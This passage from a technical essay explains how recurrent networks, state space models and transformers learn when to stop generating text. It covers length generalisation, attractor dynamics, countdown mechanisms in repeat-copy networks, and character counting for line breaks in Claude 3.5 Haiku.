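Blocking EOS prevents the decoder from choosing that token but doesn't change how the model updates its hidden states, and the text soon deteriorates, as it did in the SCAN experiment. Further training lets the model learn what to do after the point where it used to stop, but the longer captions also mentioned more objects that weren't in the picture.

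### Hidden states that training never reached

All these cases share something with a more general explanation of why recurrent models fail on long inputs, the unexplored states hypothesis. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) proposed it in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, a study of Mamba, Mamba-2 and related language models. These models can in principle process a text of any length, but many predict much worse once the text exceeds their training length. The hypothesis is that a model on a long text eventually reaches hidden states unlike any that occurred in training, and nothing guarantees good predictions from those states.

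In a small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, for example, the spread of the hidden state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. The growth came from only certain parts of the state, and most parts hardly changed. The hypothesis also explains why models trained on longer texts extrapolated better, since they reached more of the possible states during training. Longer training on short texts made extrapolation worse, which fits the hypothesis because the models had more time to specialise in the few states they reached.

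Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how strongly a prediction depends on the distant past. They let the model predict a token from the whole text, then again from a text without its first $t$ tokens, and calculated how far the two sets of probabilities differed:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{v}\big|\,q(v\mid x_0,\dots,x_T)-q(v\mid x_t,\dots,x_T)\,\big|$$

The result is 0 if removing the tokens doesn't change the model's prediction and 1 if the predictions with and without them have nothing in common. In the models that failed on long texts, the first few tokens still mattered a great deal thousands of tokens later, although one would expect them to matter very little in ordinary text. These models had apparently specialised in states that arise near the start of a text, when the hidden state begins at zero.

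If unfamiliar states are the problem, showing them to the model should solve it, and this is a prediction one can test. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued the training of finished Mamba-2 models for just 100 steps, on texts no longer than before, but let the hidden state start from something other than zero. They tried four kinds of starting state, which resemble the states of a long text more and more closely:

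| Starting state | Effect on long texts |
|---|---|
| random noise | slight improvement in the 370-million-parameter model, none in larger ones |
| random noise with the mean and spread of real final states | large improvement up to 780 million parameters, failure at 1.3 billion |
| final state of an unrelated text | success in all models up to 32,000 tokens |
| final state of the preceding part of the same text | success in all models up to 32,000 tokens |

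After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models that had trained on 2,048 tokens kept predicting well up to 128,000. The third method worked even though the model never processed a long text as a whole. Starting from a realistic hidden state was enough, even if that state came from an unrelated text. The repaired models' hidden states stayed similar after the training length. They often had larger values than the original models' states, so large values were not the problem.

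This is stronger evidence than the 2020 plots, because the researchers changed which states the model was exposed to in training and the failure went away. It also suggests why the length manifolds matter. If a bracket network's clusters stretch with position, its states at token 1,000 will be unlike those it had in training, whereas a network that ignores position will be in much the same states as at token 100. Predicting EOS would then do harm indirectly, by training the network to make late states different from early ones. Random cutoffs and borrowed starting states both weaken the link between a token's position and what is likely to occur there, which may be why both help.

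The connection remains an inference, because Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured how well models predict text and retrieve information from it, not when they stop. They also left out recurrent models with LSTM-like updates. Their results show that a recurrent model can fail on long inputs even when it doesn't have to decide where to end. The repair was less complete on a task that needs exact memory. After training from scratch on strings of 50 to 100 characters, a small Mamba-2 copied strings of 300 characters with 47% of characters right if it had trained with borrowed starting states, and 27% if it had not.

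Transformers also lose their ability to extrapolate to longer texts as training goes on. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter transformers on texts of 2,000 tokens. With the usual training setup, performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, made the decline worse. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, largely prevented the decline, but only when applied in the right place.

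Developers normally apply dropout before a normalisation step. The surviving activations are scaled up to compensate for the missing ones, which makes the whole vector larger on average, and normalisation then shrinks it. If dropout removes 30% of a contribution that makes up half of the vector's mean square, the average input to the next layer is about 9% smaller in training than in use. Vasylenko and colleagues avoided this mismatch by applying dropout after normalisation. They also took SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, limited most of its attention layers to the latest 4,000 tokens, and trained it further at the same text length:

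| Further training | Finding a hidden item, 8,000 tokens | Finding a hidden item, 256,000 tokens | Mixed long-text tasks, 4,000 tokens | Mixed long-text tasks, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without dropout | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0 |
| dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 0.9 |
| dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 25.5 |

Like an unusual starting state, dropout may help by making later layers handle a wider range of hidden states. Vasylenko and colleagues describe the problem more simply, as overfitting to the training length. The last two columns show that their remedy worsens results at that length and that results on harder tasks still decline on longer texts.

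## Is the stopping state an attractor?

Newman and colleagues call the cluster where their LSTM's hidden states stay a "length attractor." The term comes from mathematics, where an attractor must also pull in nearby states, so that a state returns after a small push.

### Fixed points, stability and basins

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, $h^*=F(h^*)$. Take a network with one unit and no input:

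$$h_{t+1}=\tanh(2h_t)$$

A state that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.954 and settles near 0.9575. One that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.9575. Zero is also a fixed point, but only a state that starts at exactly zero stays there.

The slope of the update explains the difference. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small displacement by the slope, which is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at ±0.9575. A displacement of 0.01 grows to 0.02 at zero but shrinks to 0.0017 at the other two points. In a network with many units, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the new state changes with each entry of the old one. A fixed point is stable, and so an attractor, if every eigenvalue of its Jacobian is below 1 in size. The states that converge to an attractor form its basin of attraction. In the example, one basin contains the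 positive numbers and the other the negative ones. A cycle of several states can be an attractor in the same way.

A state can move very slowly without being near a fixed point. The update $h_{t+1}=h_t+h_t^2+0.001$ has no fixed points, because every step adds at least 0.001. Near zero it adds so little that the state takes about 95 steps to get from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero is therefore a slow point, which is easy to mistake for an attractor over a few dozen steps.

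A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points that pulls in states from either side. Suppose a network has two units with values $x$ and $y$, and each step keeps $x$ the same and halves $y$. From (3, 8) the state moves to (3, 4), then (3, 2), and on towards (3, 0), so $y$ decays while $x$ stays at 3. The eigenvalues are 1 along the line and 0.5 across it. Such a line can store a count, because an input that adds 1 to $x$ moves the state to a new fixed point.

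### Finding attractors in trained networks

Running a network forward leads to its stable fixed points but not to its unstable ones. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find both kinds by minimising a measure of speed. For a network with $N$ units that updates in discrete steps, it can take the form

$$q(h)=\tfrac1N\,\lVert h-F(h)\rVert^2$$

An optimiser minimises $q$ by adjusting the hidden state while the weights stay fixed, starting from many states that the network visits in normal use. A state is a fixed point if $q$ reaches zero and a slow point if $q$ is small but not zero. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at these points show which directions are stable.

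In one test, Sussillo and Barak used a 1,000-unit network that had to remember three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could flip. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable attractors, one for each combination of bits. Most of the others had a single unstable direction. As they gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's state moved closer to one of these unstable points, then crossed to the next memory. The unstable points helped explain how the network switched between attractors.

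Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained LSTMs, GRUs and other recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, and found about 500 approximate fixed points in each architecture, spread along a curve. When they started a network from a state it had reached while reading an ordinary review and gave it no further input, the hidden state nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

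An eigenvalue $\lambda$ also shows how long a displacement of the network's state lasts. The displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size in $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps, which is about 100 steps for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words, displacements lasted about 1,000 tokens along the slowest direction and about 100 along the next two. The slowest direction ran along the curve of fixed points. Positive words pushed the state one way along this curve, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect, so the state's position on the curve tracked the running balance of positive and negative words.

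*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) confirmed that a GRU trained on a toy version of the task has a line attractor, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that with more than two categories the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape, such as a triangle for three categories.

### The evidence for length attractors

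Newman and colleagues do not report fixed points, Jacobians or perturbations. Their evidence is the PCA plots and, in the appendix, the paths of a few hand-picked sequences. Even the longest of these sequences spends only about 15 steps in the cluster, and a slow point could easily hold a state for that long.

The appendix also lists some of the network's answers, which give mixed evidence for a fixed point. One ends with "run" 17 times in a row, as one would expect if the state had reached a fixed point. But for "look around left thrice", the network ended with "look, jump, look, jump, look, jump, look, look". A given hidden state always produces the same scores, so the network can't have been at a fixed point while its output alternated, though it may have been in a cycle.

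Such a cycle can arise because the decoder feeds each token it writes back into the network. The update is $h_{t+1}=F(h_t,y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the latest token. While one token repeats, the network receives a constant input, and its fixed points depend on that input. For example, a counter that adds its input to a total has a fixed point at every value when the input is 0, but none when the input is always 1.

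Feedback can also keep a network from reaching a fixed point that would otherwise attract it. Suppose the update is $h_{t+1}=0.5h_t+u_t$, where token *a* contributes $u=1$ and token *b* contributes $u=-1$. Repeating *a* takes the state to 2, and repeating *b* takes it to −2. If the network outputs *a* when $h$ is positive and *b* when it is negative, it settles at one of these points. If it does the opposite, the state eventually alternates between 2/3 and −2/3, and the output alternates with it. A search with zero input, as in the sentiment networks, would miss both the fixed points and the alternation. For the SCAN network, one would have to search separately for each token and check that the network outputs that token at the fixed point.

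### Why stopping doesn't require an attractor

Generation and training sequences both end at EOS, so training doesn't directly determine whether the state would then stay in the stopping region, leave it or cycle. A network can stop on time even if its state would leave the region one step later. Researchers can observe this behaviour only by blocking EOS, which makes the runner-up token the next input.

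Dräger's linear state space models show that a network can stop correctly without an attractor in the stopping region. After the instructions, the models receive neither input nor their own output, so the update is just $h_{t+1}=Ah_t$. In such a system only the zero state can be an attractor. If the network could stay at another state or cycle, it could also stay at a copy 1% larger and would never return to the original. At zero every output score is 0, so EOS doesn't score higher than any other token. All five models still stopped at the intended step on every test sequence, so they must have produced EOS at states they were only passing through.

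Dräger's $\tanh$ networks could in principle have an attractor in the stopping region. States with the same number of tokens left converge, but they keep moving together towards the end, so their convergence is not evidence of a resting point.

### What "attractor" means in a transformer

The definition is harder to apply to transformers. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a transformer's state during text generation is its whole context. The context gains a token at every step, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Statements about attractors can then apply only to part of the state, such as the most recent tokens. Researchers also use "attractor" to describe changes from layer to layer and text that repeats, and the evidence differs in each case.

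In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) handle the growing context by treating it as a fixed-length window that drops its oldest entry. They made tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings and followed the hidden state of the newest token from one token to the next. The states stayed within a limited region, but those from nearly identical prompts moved apart in sudden jumps, which they interpret as chaos. A chaotic system can have an attractor, but its states never settle. The jumps may also have a simpler cause, because a tiny change in the scores has little effect until it changes which token the model chooses.

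*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes that correct and false answers have separate basins of attraction. Interventions on activations at layer 20 corrected at most 29.2% of false answers, against a baseline of 10.4%, but corrupted between 58% and 67% of correct ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the false basin is deeper. But there are usually many more ways to be wrong than right, so the imbalance might appear even without basins. A more direct test would be to disturb a state slightly and see whether it returns.

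Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, disturbed hidden states by replacing Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream at a chosen layer with various points from the plane of the top two PCA directions. They then followed it through the next layers. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the residual stream tended to return towards its usual path, but after changes at layer 0 it often ended up far away. They call the dynamics "attractor-like", which is reasonable as a loose description. But they used a single prompt for this experiment and observed the recovery in only two dimensions. Each layer also has its own weights, so no single update repeats and the usual definition of a fixed point doesn't apply.

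One can still calculate a Jacobian for each layer. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the directions one layer stretches most are largely unrelated to those the next layer stretches most. The eigenvalues of a single layer's Jacobian are therefore a poor guide to whether a disturbance will grow or shrink over the whole network.

Looped models apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can have true fixed points. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested whether they reach them by running models for up to 128 rounds. In one model, Ouro, the change from round to round kept shrinking to a low level, but the model didn't reach a fixed point. Shrinking steps don't guarantee convergence, because steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero while their sum grows without limit.

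When a language model gets stuck repeating a phrase, the token sequence is periodic even though the context keeps growing. Duan and colleagues, who call this a "closed attractor state", found that reasoning models attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once repetitions fill the recent text, the text the model mostly attends to is almost the same in every round, which makes another repetition more likely. This helps explain why the hidden states in the loops they studied became nearly identical from one round to the next.

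Random sampling can still break such a loop. Farid treats the loop as a well with a barrier $\Delta$, the smallest gap in score between the token that continues the loop and its closest rival. At a low sampling temperature $T$, the chance of escape in one round is roughly $e^{-\Delta/T}$ if there is one such rival. With a gap of 5, that is about one in 150 at a temperature of 1, and one in 22,000 at 0.5. This formula follows directly from the softmax, so how the gap changes is more informative. In GPT-2 and Pythia, an older family of open models, the gap grew with repetition and then levelled off. Such a loop can therefore last a very long time, but it isn't permanent.

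Repeated rewriting fits the definition better, because the model starts each round with only the latest text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The results soon began to alternate between two similar versions. On a scale where 1 means that every paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B 0.60. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts or four models, as one would expect of an attractor. But the pattern is in whole texts, all of which the model ended normally.

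### Should the name stay?

The term "length attractor" has some merit as a loose description. The states stayed together in the plots, and the long repetition of "run" suggests that the network sometimes got stuck. A useful test of whether the cluster is an attractor would be to push a state out of it and see whether it comes back.

Readers may take the result of this experiment for granted. Dräger, summarising the 2020 paper, already calls the clusters "terminal attractors". The name also implies that a pull towards the cluster ends the sequence, but the linear models stop well without one. In transformers, the better evidence for attractor-like behaviour comes from loops that keep a model from stopping. "EOS cluster" would describe what Newman and colleagues saw without implying more.

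The SCAN network is small enough to test directly for an attractor. It has two layers of 200 units and no attention, so 800 numbers and the latest token determine its next state and output. One could block EOS, feed the network "run" repeatedly, search for a fixed point and compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there. If they were all below 1 in magnitude and the network kept choosing "run" at that point, the cluster would contain an attractor in the strict sense, at least for that token with EOS blocked.

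## How does a recurrent network reach its stopping point on time?

A network that stops while its hidden state is only passing through the stopping region has to enter that region at the right step. To find out how networks time this, Dräger trained small ones on the repeat-copy task, in which a network reads a short sequence and then writes it out a requested number of times. Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka introduced the task in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). They trained a network with an external memory on up to ten repetitions. When tested on more, it still copied the sequence fairly accurately but failed to track how many repetitions it had completed, and it produced the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

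### The task and the hitting time

In Dräger's version, the sequence has eight symbols from an alphabet of 16. An instruction then specifies two, three or four copies, so the correct output is 16, 24 or 32 symbols followed by EOS. Five $\tanh$ networks and five linear state space models learned the task, each with a hidden state of 128 numbers. On new sequences, all ten stopped at the right step, and the only copying error was one wrong symbol in one sequence.

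The networks receive no input while they write, not even their own output, so the update is just $h_{t+1}=F(h_t)$ and each state has a definite hitting time, the number of steps until the network stops:

$$\tau(h)=\min\{u\ge 0 : m(F^u(h))>0\}$$

Here $m$ is the EOS margin and $F^u$ means applying the update $u$ times. For example, a network might have a single unit whose state $h$ doubles at every step, with an EOS margin of $h-1$. If $h$ starts at 0.1, it goes through 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 to 1.6, so the hitting time is 4. If it starts at 0.05, the hitting time is 5. The margin is negative at both starting points, but the small difference between them already determines which run ends first.

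In the repeat-copy task, the first output state must have a hitting time of 16 after an instruction for two copies and 32 after one for four, while storing the same eight symbols in both cases. To isolate the effect of the instruction, Dräger ran the same sequence with two different instructions, $J$ and $K$, and subtracted one hidden state from the other at every step:

$$\Delta_t=h_t^{J}-h_t^{K}$$

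This trajectory difference is zero until the network reads the instruction. After that, the difference must include whatever makes one run stop before the other.

### How tanh networks carry the difference

In a $\tanh$ network without input, each step multiplies the state by the recurrent matrix $W_h$ and applies $\tanh$ to every entry. Suppose that, just before the $\tanh$, a unit has the value $a$ in one run and $b$ in the other. Then

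$$\tanh(a)-\tanh(b)=s\,(a-b),\qquad s=\frac{\tanh(a)-\tanh(b)}{a-b}$$

and the factor $s$ is never greater than 1. If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.30. If $a=3$ and $b=2.5$, the same gap shrinks to 0.008, because $\tanh$ is almost flat there. For all units together,

$$\Delta_{t+1}=D_{t+1}W_h\,\Delta_t$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_{t+1}$ contains the factors. $W_h$ mixes the difference across units in the same way at every step, and $D_{t+1}$ then shrinks it by an amount that depends on the current states of both runs. The Jacobian describes only small displacements, but this equation is exact for differences of any size.

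The equation holds for every $\tanh$ network, so it doesn't by itself explain how these networks stop on time. Dräger therefore replaced the shrinking factors with altered ones and calculated how the difference would change during the last copy of the shorter run. Adding the result to the states of the longer run should give the output of the shorter run.

| Shrinking factors | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
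| exact | 100% |
| none (all equal to 1) | 0% |
| shuffled among units | 1.0% |
| averaged over units | 9.1% |
| shifted in time | 31.6% |
| taken from other sequences | 66.9% |
| averaged over many sequences at the same step | 85.9% |

The units that shrink the difference and the timing of that shrinkage evidently matter a great deal, and more than the symbols the network is copying. However, these results are calculations rather than interventions, because the network never continued from the altered states.

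The eigenvalues of $W_h$ don't explain the timing either. In a similar calculation, Dräger replaced $W_h$ with a matrix with the same eigenvalues but orthogonal eigenvectors, and only 1.9% of the stopping times were still correct.

### Different instructions, the same countdown

A network could solve the task by storing the number of copies requested, counting the copies it has written, and stopping when the count reaches that number. Or it could store only the number of copies left. To distinguish these strategies, one can compare a four-copy run after two copies with a three-copy run after one. Both runs have two copies left, so their hidden states should be the same if the network stores only the number left.

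States with equal remaining counts nearly merged. For the same symbols and the same position within a copy, they were on average only 0.165 times as far apart as states whose counts differed by one copy. Their cosine similarity was between 0.996 and 0.998, but this is less informative, because the same figures imply a similarity of roughly 0.9 even for states one copy apart. The degree of merging varied, and at the worst combination of count and position, the distance ratio was 0.862.

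Within each copy, the hidden state follows a path that depends on the symbols. After Dräger subtracted each copy's average state, the paths of successive copies had a cosine similarity of 0.939, compared with about zero for paths from different sequences. The full path is like a coil in which each copy is one turn, and the turns advance along the coil's axis as fewer copies remain.

To test whether this movement controls stopping, Dräger tried to shift a state along by one turn. The shift is an affine function, meaning a linear map plus a constant:

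$$T(h)=h+\bar\delta+M(h-\bar h)$$

Dräger fitted the shift on 256 sequences by pairing each state at the boundary between two copies with the state at the same output step of a run that was to make one copy fewer. Here $\bar h$ is the average starting state, $\bar\delta$ is the average change, and the matrix $M$ adjusts the change to the individual state. Dräger then applied the shift once at a copy boundary in new sequences and let the unchanged network continue. The network should then stop one copy early.

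| Change to the hidden state | Stopped on time | Symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| fitted shift | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| average change only | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| fitted after shuffling the target states | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| fitted shift applied to the average target state | 52.0% | 4.6% | 0% |

The contrast between 94.4% and 0% makes the effect on timing look larger than it is. Under the last two controls, the network never produced the correct output because the stored symbols were destroyed, but it still stopped at the new time in about half of the runs. The average change is a more useful comparison because it doesn't depend on the symbols. It still produced the correct shorter output in almost three quarters of runs, so most of the change needed to remove a copy is the same for every sequence.

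The experiment shows that editing the hidden state can change the stopping time, but it doesn't show how the network stores that time. The paired states come from the same output step, so the network has made the same number of copies in both. If the network stored the instruction and its progress separately, a shift that lowered the stored instruction by one would have worked just as well. The evidence for a shared countdown therefore comes mainly from the distances between states.

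It is also unclear whether the network counts down the remaining tokens or keeps separate counts of copies and position. With $n$ copies left, including the current one, and $p$ symbols of the current copy written, $8n-p$ tokens remain. Each total corresponds to only one pair of counts. For example, twelve tokens left always means two copies left with four symbols written. Both explanations therefore predict the same states. Sequences of different lengths could distinguish them, because two copies of a four-symbol sequence and one copy of an eight-symbol sequence both leave eight tokens.

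Dräger also trained five $\tanh$ networks on counts from one to six, and four learned the task. Two of these had the same shared states and responded to the shift in the same way. In the other two, the states still depended substantially on the original instruction when many copies remained, so a network can stop on time without a fully shared countdown.

### Rotations that cancel and then align

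The linear state space models use a different mechanism, based on the 64 rotation blocks in their matrix $A$. Each block rotates one plane of the hidden state. Because the output scores are also linear, the instruction's effect on the EOS margin is the sum of the contributions from these 64 planes, as long as the highest-scoring token other than EOS stays the same.

Two planes are enough to show how such a sum can trigger EOS at a particular step. Suppose the angle in the first plane starts at 180° and increases by 30° per step, while the angle in the second starts at 0° and increases by 60° per step. Each plane adds the cosine of its angle to the EOS margin, and the rest of the model adds −1.5.

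| Step | First plane | Second plane | Sum | EOS margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.37 | −1.87 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.37 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The two planes' contributions cancel at first and reinforce each other at step 6, where the model stops. The stopping time depends on the angles at which the planes start and how fast they turn, not on a step count stored in either plane.

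If the second plane starts half a turn further ahead, the sum never exceeds 1 and the model never stops. Moving both planes forward by a quarter turn preserves the angle between them, but their sum reaches 1.73 at step 4, so the model stops two steps early. The model stops on time only if the planes line up with each other and with the direction that favours EOS.

Dräger made similar changes in the trained models by rotating the trajectory difference eight, four or one steps before the end. When each plane turned by its own random angle, between 1.5% and 4.7% of runs still stopped at the intended step, depending on the model, compared with 27% to 32% when all planes turned by the same random angle. The copied symbols were almost always correct in both cases. A success rate of around 30% is consistent with the models tolerating a common rotation of up to about 50° in either direction.

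The planes align only partly at the stopping step. Dräger measured their coherence by dividing the length of their summed contribution by the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the individual contributions. With 64 planes, this ratio would be about 1 if the phases were random and can be at most 8. At the stopping step it was between 2.6 and 3.6.

The rotations can't show whether the size of each plane's contribution also affects the timing, because they left those sizes unchanged. But growth in the overall trajectory difference does not trigger EOS in these models. During the last copy, the difference shrank to 61–65% of its earlier size, while a larger share of it affected the EOS comparisons. In the $\tanh$ networks, the difference grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

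In a linear model, adding a vector $v$ to the state adds $A^uv$ to the state $u$ steps later, whatever symbols the model is storing. A single direction can therefore change the stopping time for every sequence. Dräger looked for a direction $\xi$ such that adding $(r-3)\xi$ at the start of a three-copy run would produce $r$ copies, so one copy requires $-2\xi$ and five require $2\xi$. Dräger fitted $\xi$ using one, two and five copies. On new sequences, between 91% and 97% of outputs were entirely correct, depending on the model. The setting for four copies worked every time, although it was not used in the fitting, but the setting for six copies failed.

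The models had trained on at most four copies, but the fitting included five, so this isn't evidence that the direction extends to new counts. It also doesn't show that the instructions themselves work along this direction. When Dräger used the average difference between the instructions instead, only 55% to 72% of outputs were correct. Random directions of the same length almost never worked.

### Could larger state space models do this?

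Phase alignment requires rotation, which many large state space models lack. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, point out that the transitions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 only make old information decay. Mamba-3's transitions also rotate it. *Mamba-3* (2026) proves that a state space model with complex numbers is equivalent to one with real numbers and rotation blocks, much like the blocks in the small models above.

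Liang and Song set all the rotation angles to zero in two versions of a trained Mamba-3 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 64,000 tokens of text from books, perplexity rose from 20.6 to 851 in one version and from 20.5 to 309 in the other. The models evidently rely on their phases. But models trained without rotation from the start predicted ordinary text almost as well as those with it, so language modelling doesn't require phases.

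Neither result is about stopping. Mamba-3's angles also depend on the input, so its planes don't rotate by a fixed amount with each token. To use them as clocks in ordinary text, the model would have to learn angles that track how many tokens have passed, even as the words change.

### Countdowns and changes of speed

Recurrent networks can also control timing by moving their hidden states along the same path at different speeds. Bi and Zhou (2019), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained networks to reproduce time intervals of different lengths. After the starting signal, the hidden states followed similar paths for every interval, at a speed inversely proportional to the interval's length. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes a network in which the input sets the two ends of the path and the speed between them.

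If a network counts down to its stopping point, hidden states from runs of different lengths match when the same number of steps remains. If only the speed changes between runs, states match when the same fraction of the run remains, so a two-copy run with one copy left would resemble a four-copy run with two left. The distances between states in Dräger's $\tanh$ networks fit a countdown better.

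Grant and colleagues trained a GRU on a version of their counting task in which the tokens to be counted and the tokens of the response were identical. In a PCA plot, the network's state moved along a line during the response, at a speed that appeared to depend on how many tokens it had to write. To check this, they wrote a small program that works in this way and tested whether the network's state contained the program's variables.

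For each variable, the researchers looked for a set of directions in the hidden state that could carry it. They then swapped the values along these directions between two runs and checked whether the network produced the number of tokens predicted by the program. When the directions for different variables had to be perpendicular, swapping the progress variable in the speed-changing program produced the predicted number in only 58.1% of trials. Swapping a single count that goes up and then down did so in 37.0% of trials over several networks. Without that restriction, the success rate was 89.4% for the speed-changing program and 99.1% for the single count.

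This result doesn't clearly favor the countdown, because two separate counts, one of tokens read and one of tokens written, also succeeded in 97% to 98% of trials under the looser method. Subtracting one from the other gives the single count, so a method that allows any linear combination can't easily distinguish these programs.

The evidence is clearer when the response tokens differ from the tokens to be counted. In that case, with perpendicular directions, swapping the single count worked in 94.6% of trials for GRUs and 99.3% for LSTMs, compared with 42% to 54% for the two separate counts. These experiments isolate a count better than Dräger's shift does, because they leave the other directions in the hidden state unchanged and can move a value from the counting-up phase into the countdown. But the task is simpler, since every response token is the same and the network has no symbols to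 remember. The GRUs' counts also weren't perfectly discrete. Swaps failed more often with large numbers and when the old and new counts were far apart.

### Why small networks are a limited guide

All these networks are small, and size can change how a network solves a task. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens once (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). GRUs with 1,024 units stored the token at each position in separate directions of the hidden state. Swapping the values along these directions between sequences gave the expected output every time, but never did in GRUs with 48 or 64 units. These smaller networks stored tokens from different positions at different magnitudes, in overlapping directions.

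The solution can also change during training. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes a network that learned to delay its output by 150 milliseconds. Early in training, the delay came from a line of slow points, which later became a circular pattern. Dräger's models may also have passed through other solutions before reaching the ones described here.

The number of layers also limits how a transformer can count. Grant and colleagues prove that if each position computes a running total from the previous position's total, the transformer needs at least one attention layer per update, because each layer can pass the new total on by only one position. Their two-layer transformers couldn't count to 20 this way. Replacing the newest position's vector had little effect on those with rotary encoding, which continued as before in 96.4% of trials.

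Grant and colleagues tested whether a transformer instead stops by summing the earlier tokens. They took a one-layer model without position encodings and added an extra response token's contribution to the attention sum. The position of EOS changed as predicted in every trial. The theorem doesn't rule out such sums, and a model that writes intermediate results into its text can read a running total from that text.

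A count that a probe finds in a large language model isn't necessarily the one the model uses. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on counting tasks. A linear probe found the running count at every depth tested. Replacing the final layer's whole state with the state from another prompt made the model give that prompt's answer, but replacing only the coordinate that the probe had found never did.

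## How does a language model know that a line of text is about to end?

The best-understood count in a large language model is the count of characters it uses to predict line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text well, a model has to output a newline token whenever the next word would no longer fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this. Predicting a newline is similar to predicting the EOS token, although the output continues after a newline. In both cases, something in the hidden state has to push one token's score above all others at the right step.

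One prompt has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so a newline should come next. In a version about element 50, adding "tin" would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the model should write the word. The input doesn't include character counts or the limit, so the model has to infer the limit from earlier lines, which can leave some doubt. The prompt's first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79 in the aluminum version.

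Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a set of prose texts, wrapped the text again at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, and tested Haiku on the result. The model adapted to every width by about the third line. Varying the width also keeps the number of characters written on a line from determining the number remaining.

### Adding up the characters

A token's embedding already contains information about how many characters the token has. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters since the last newline. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the principle with a single imaginary head. It gives every token since the newline a small attention weight $\alpha$ and leaves the rest of its attention on the newline, which contributes nothing. If each token contributes its length $c_j$ along one fixed direction, the output after $n$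 tokens is

$$\alpha\,(c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n)$$

With $\alpha=0.04$, tokens of 7, 5 and 7 characters give $0.04 \times (7+5+7) = 0.76$. The method works for up to 25 tokens, which use all the available attention.

The real heads are cruder, and the model combines several of them to estimate the character count. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, during which its output indicates a count between 5 and 20. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output then defaults to about 40, the length of eight tokens with five characters each, and shifts down if those tokens are short or up if they are long. Other heads switch from the newline to the tokens at different points, so together the heads can distinguish counts that no single head could. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with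 an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. MLPs contribute much less.

Haiku therefore recomputes the count at every token by attending back over the line, much as Grant and colleagues' small transformers recounted their demonstration tokens. The heads in the second layer can also use the first layer's estimates, which makes the count more precise.

### Why the count lies on a curve

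To see how Haiku stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its hidden states at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. The averages form a curve that resembles a helix in the first three directions. Researchers call this a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which one quantity varies smoothly.

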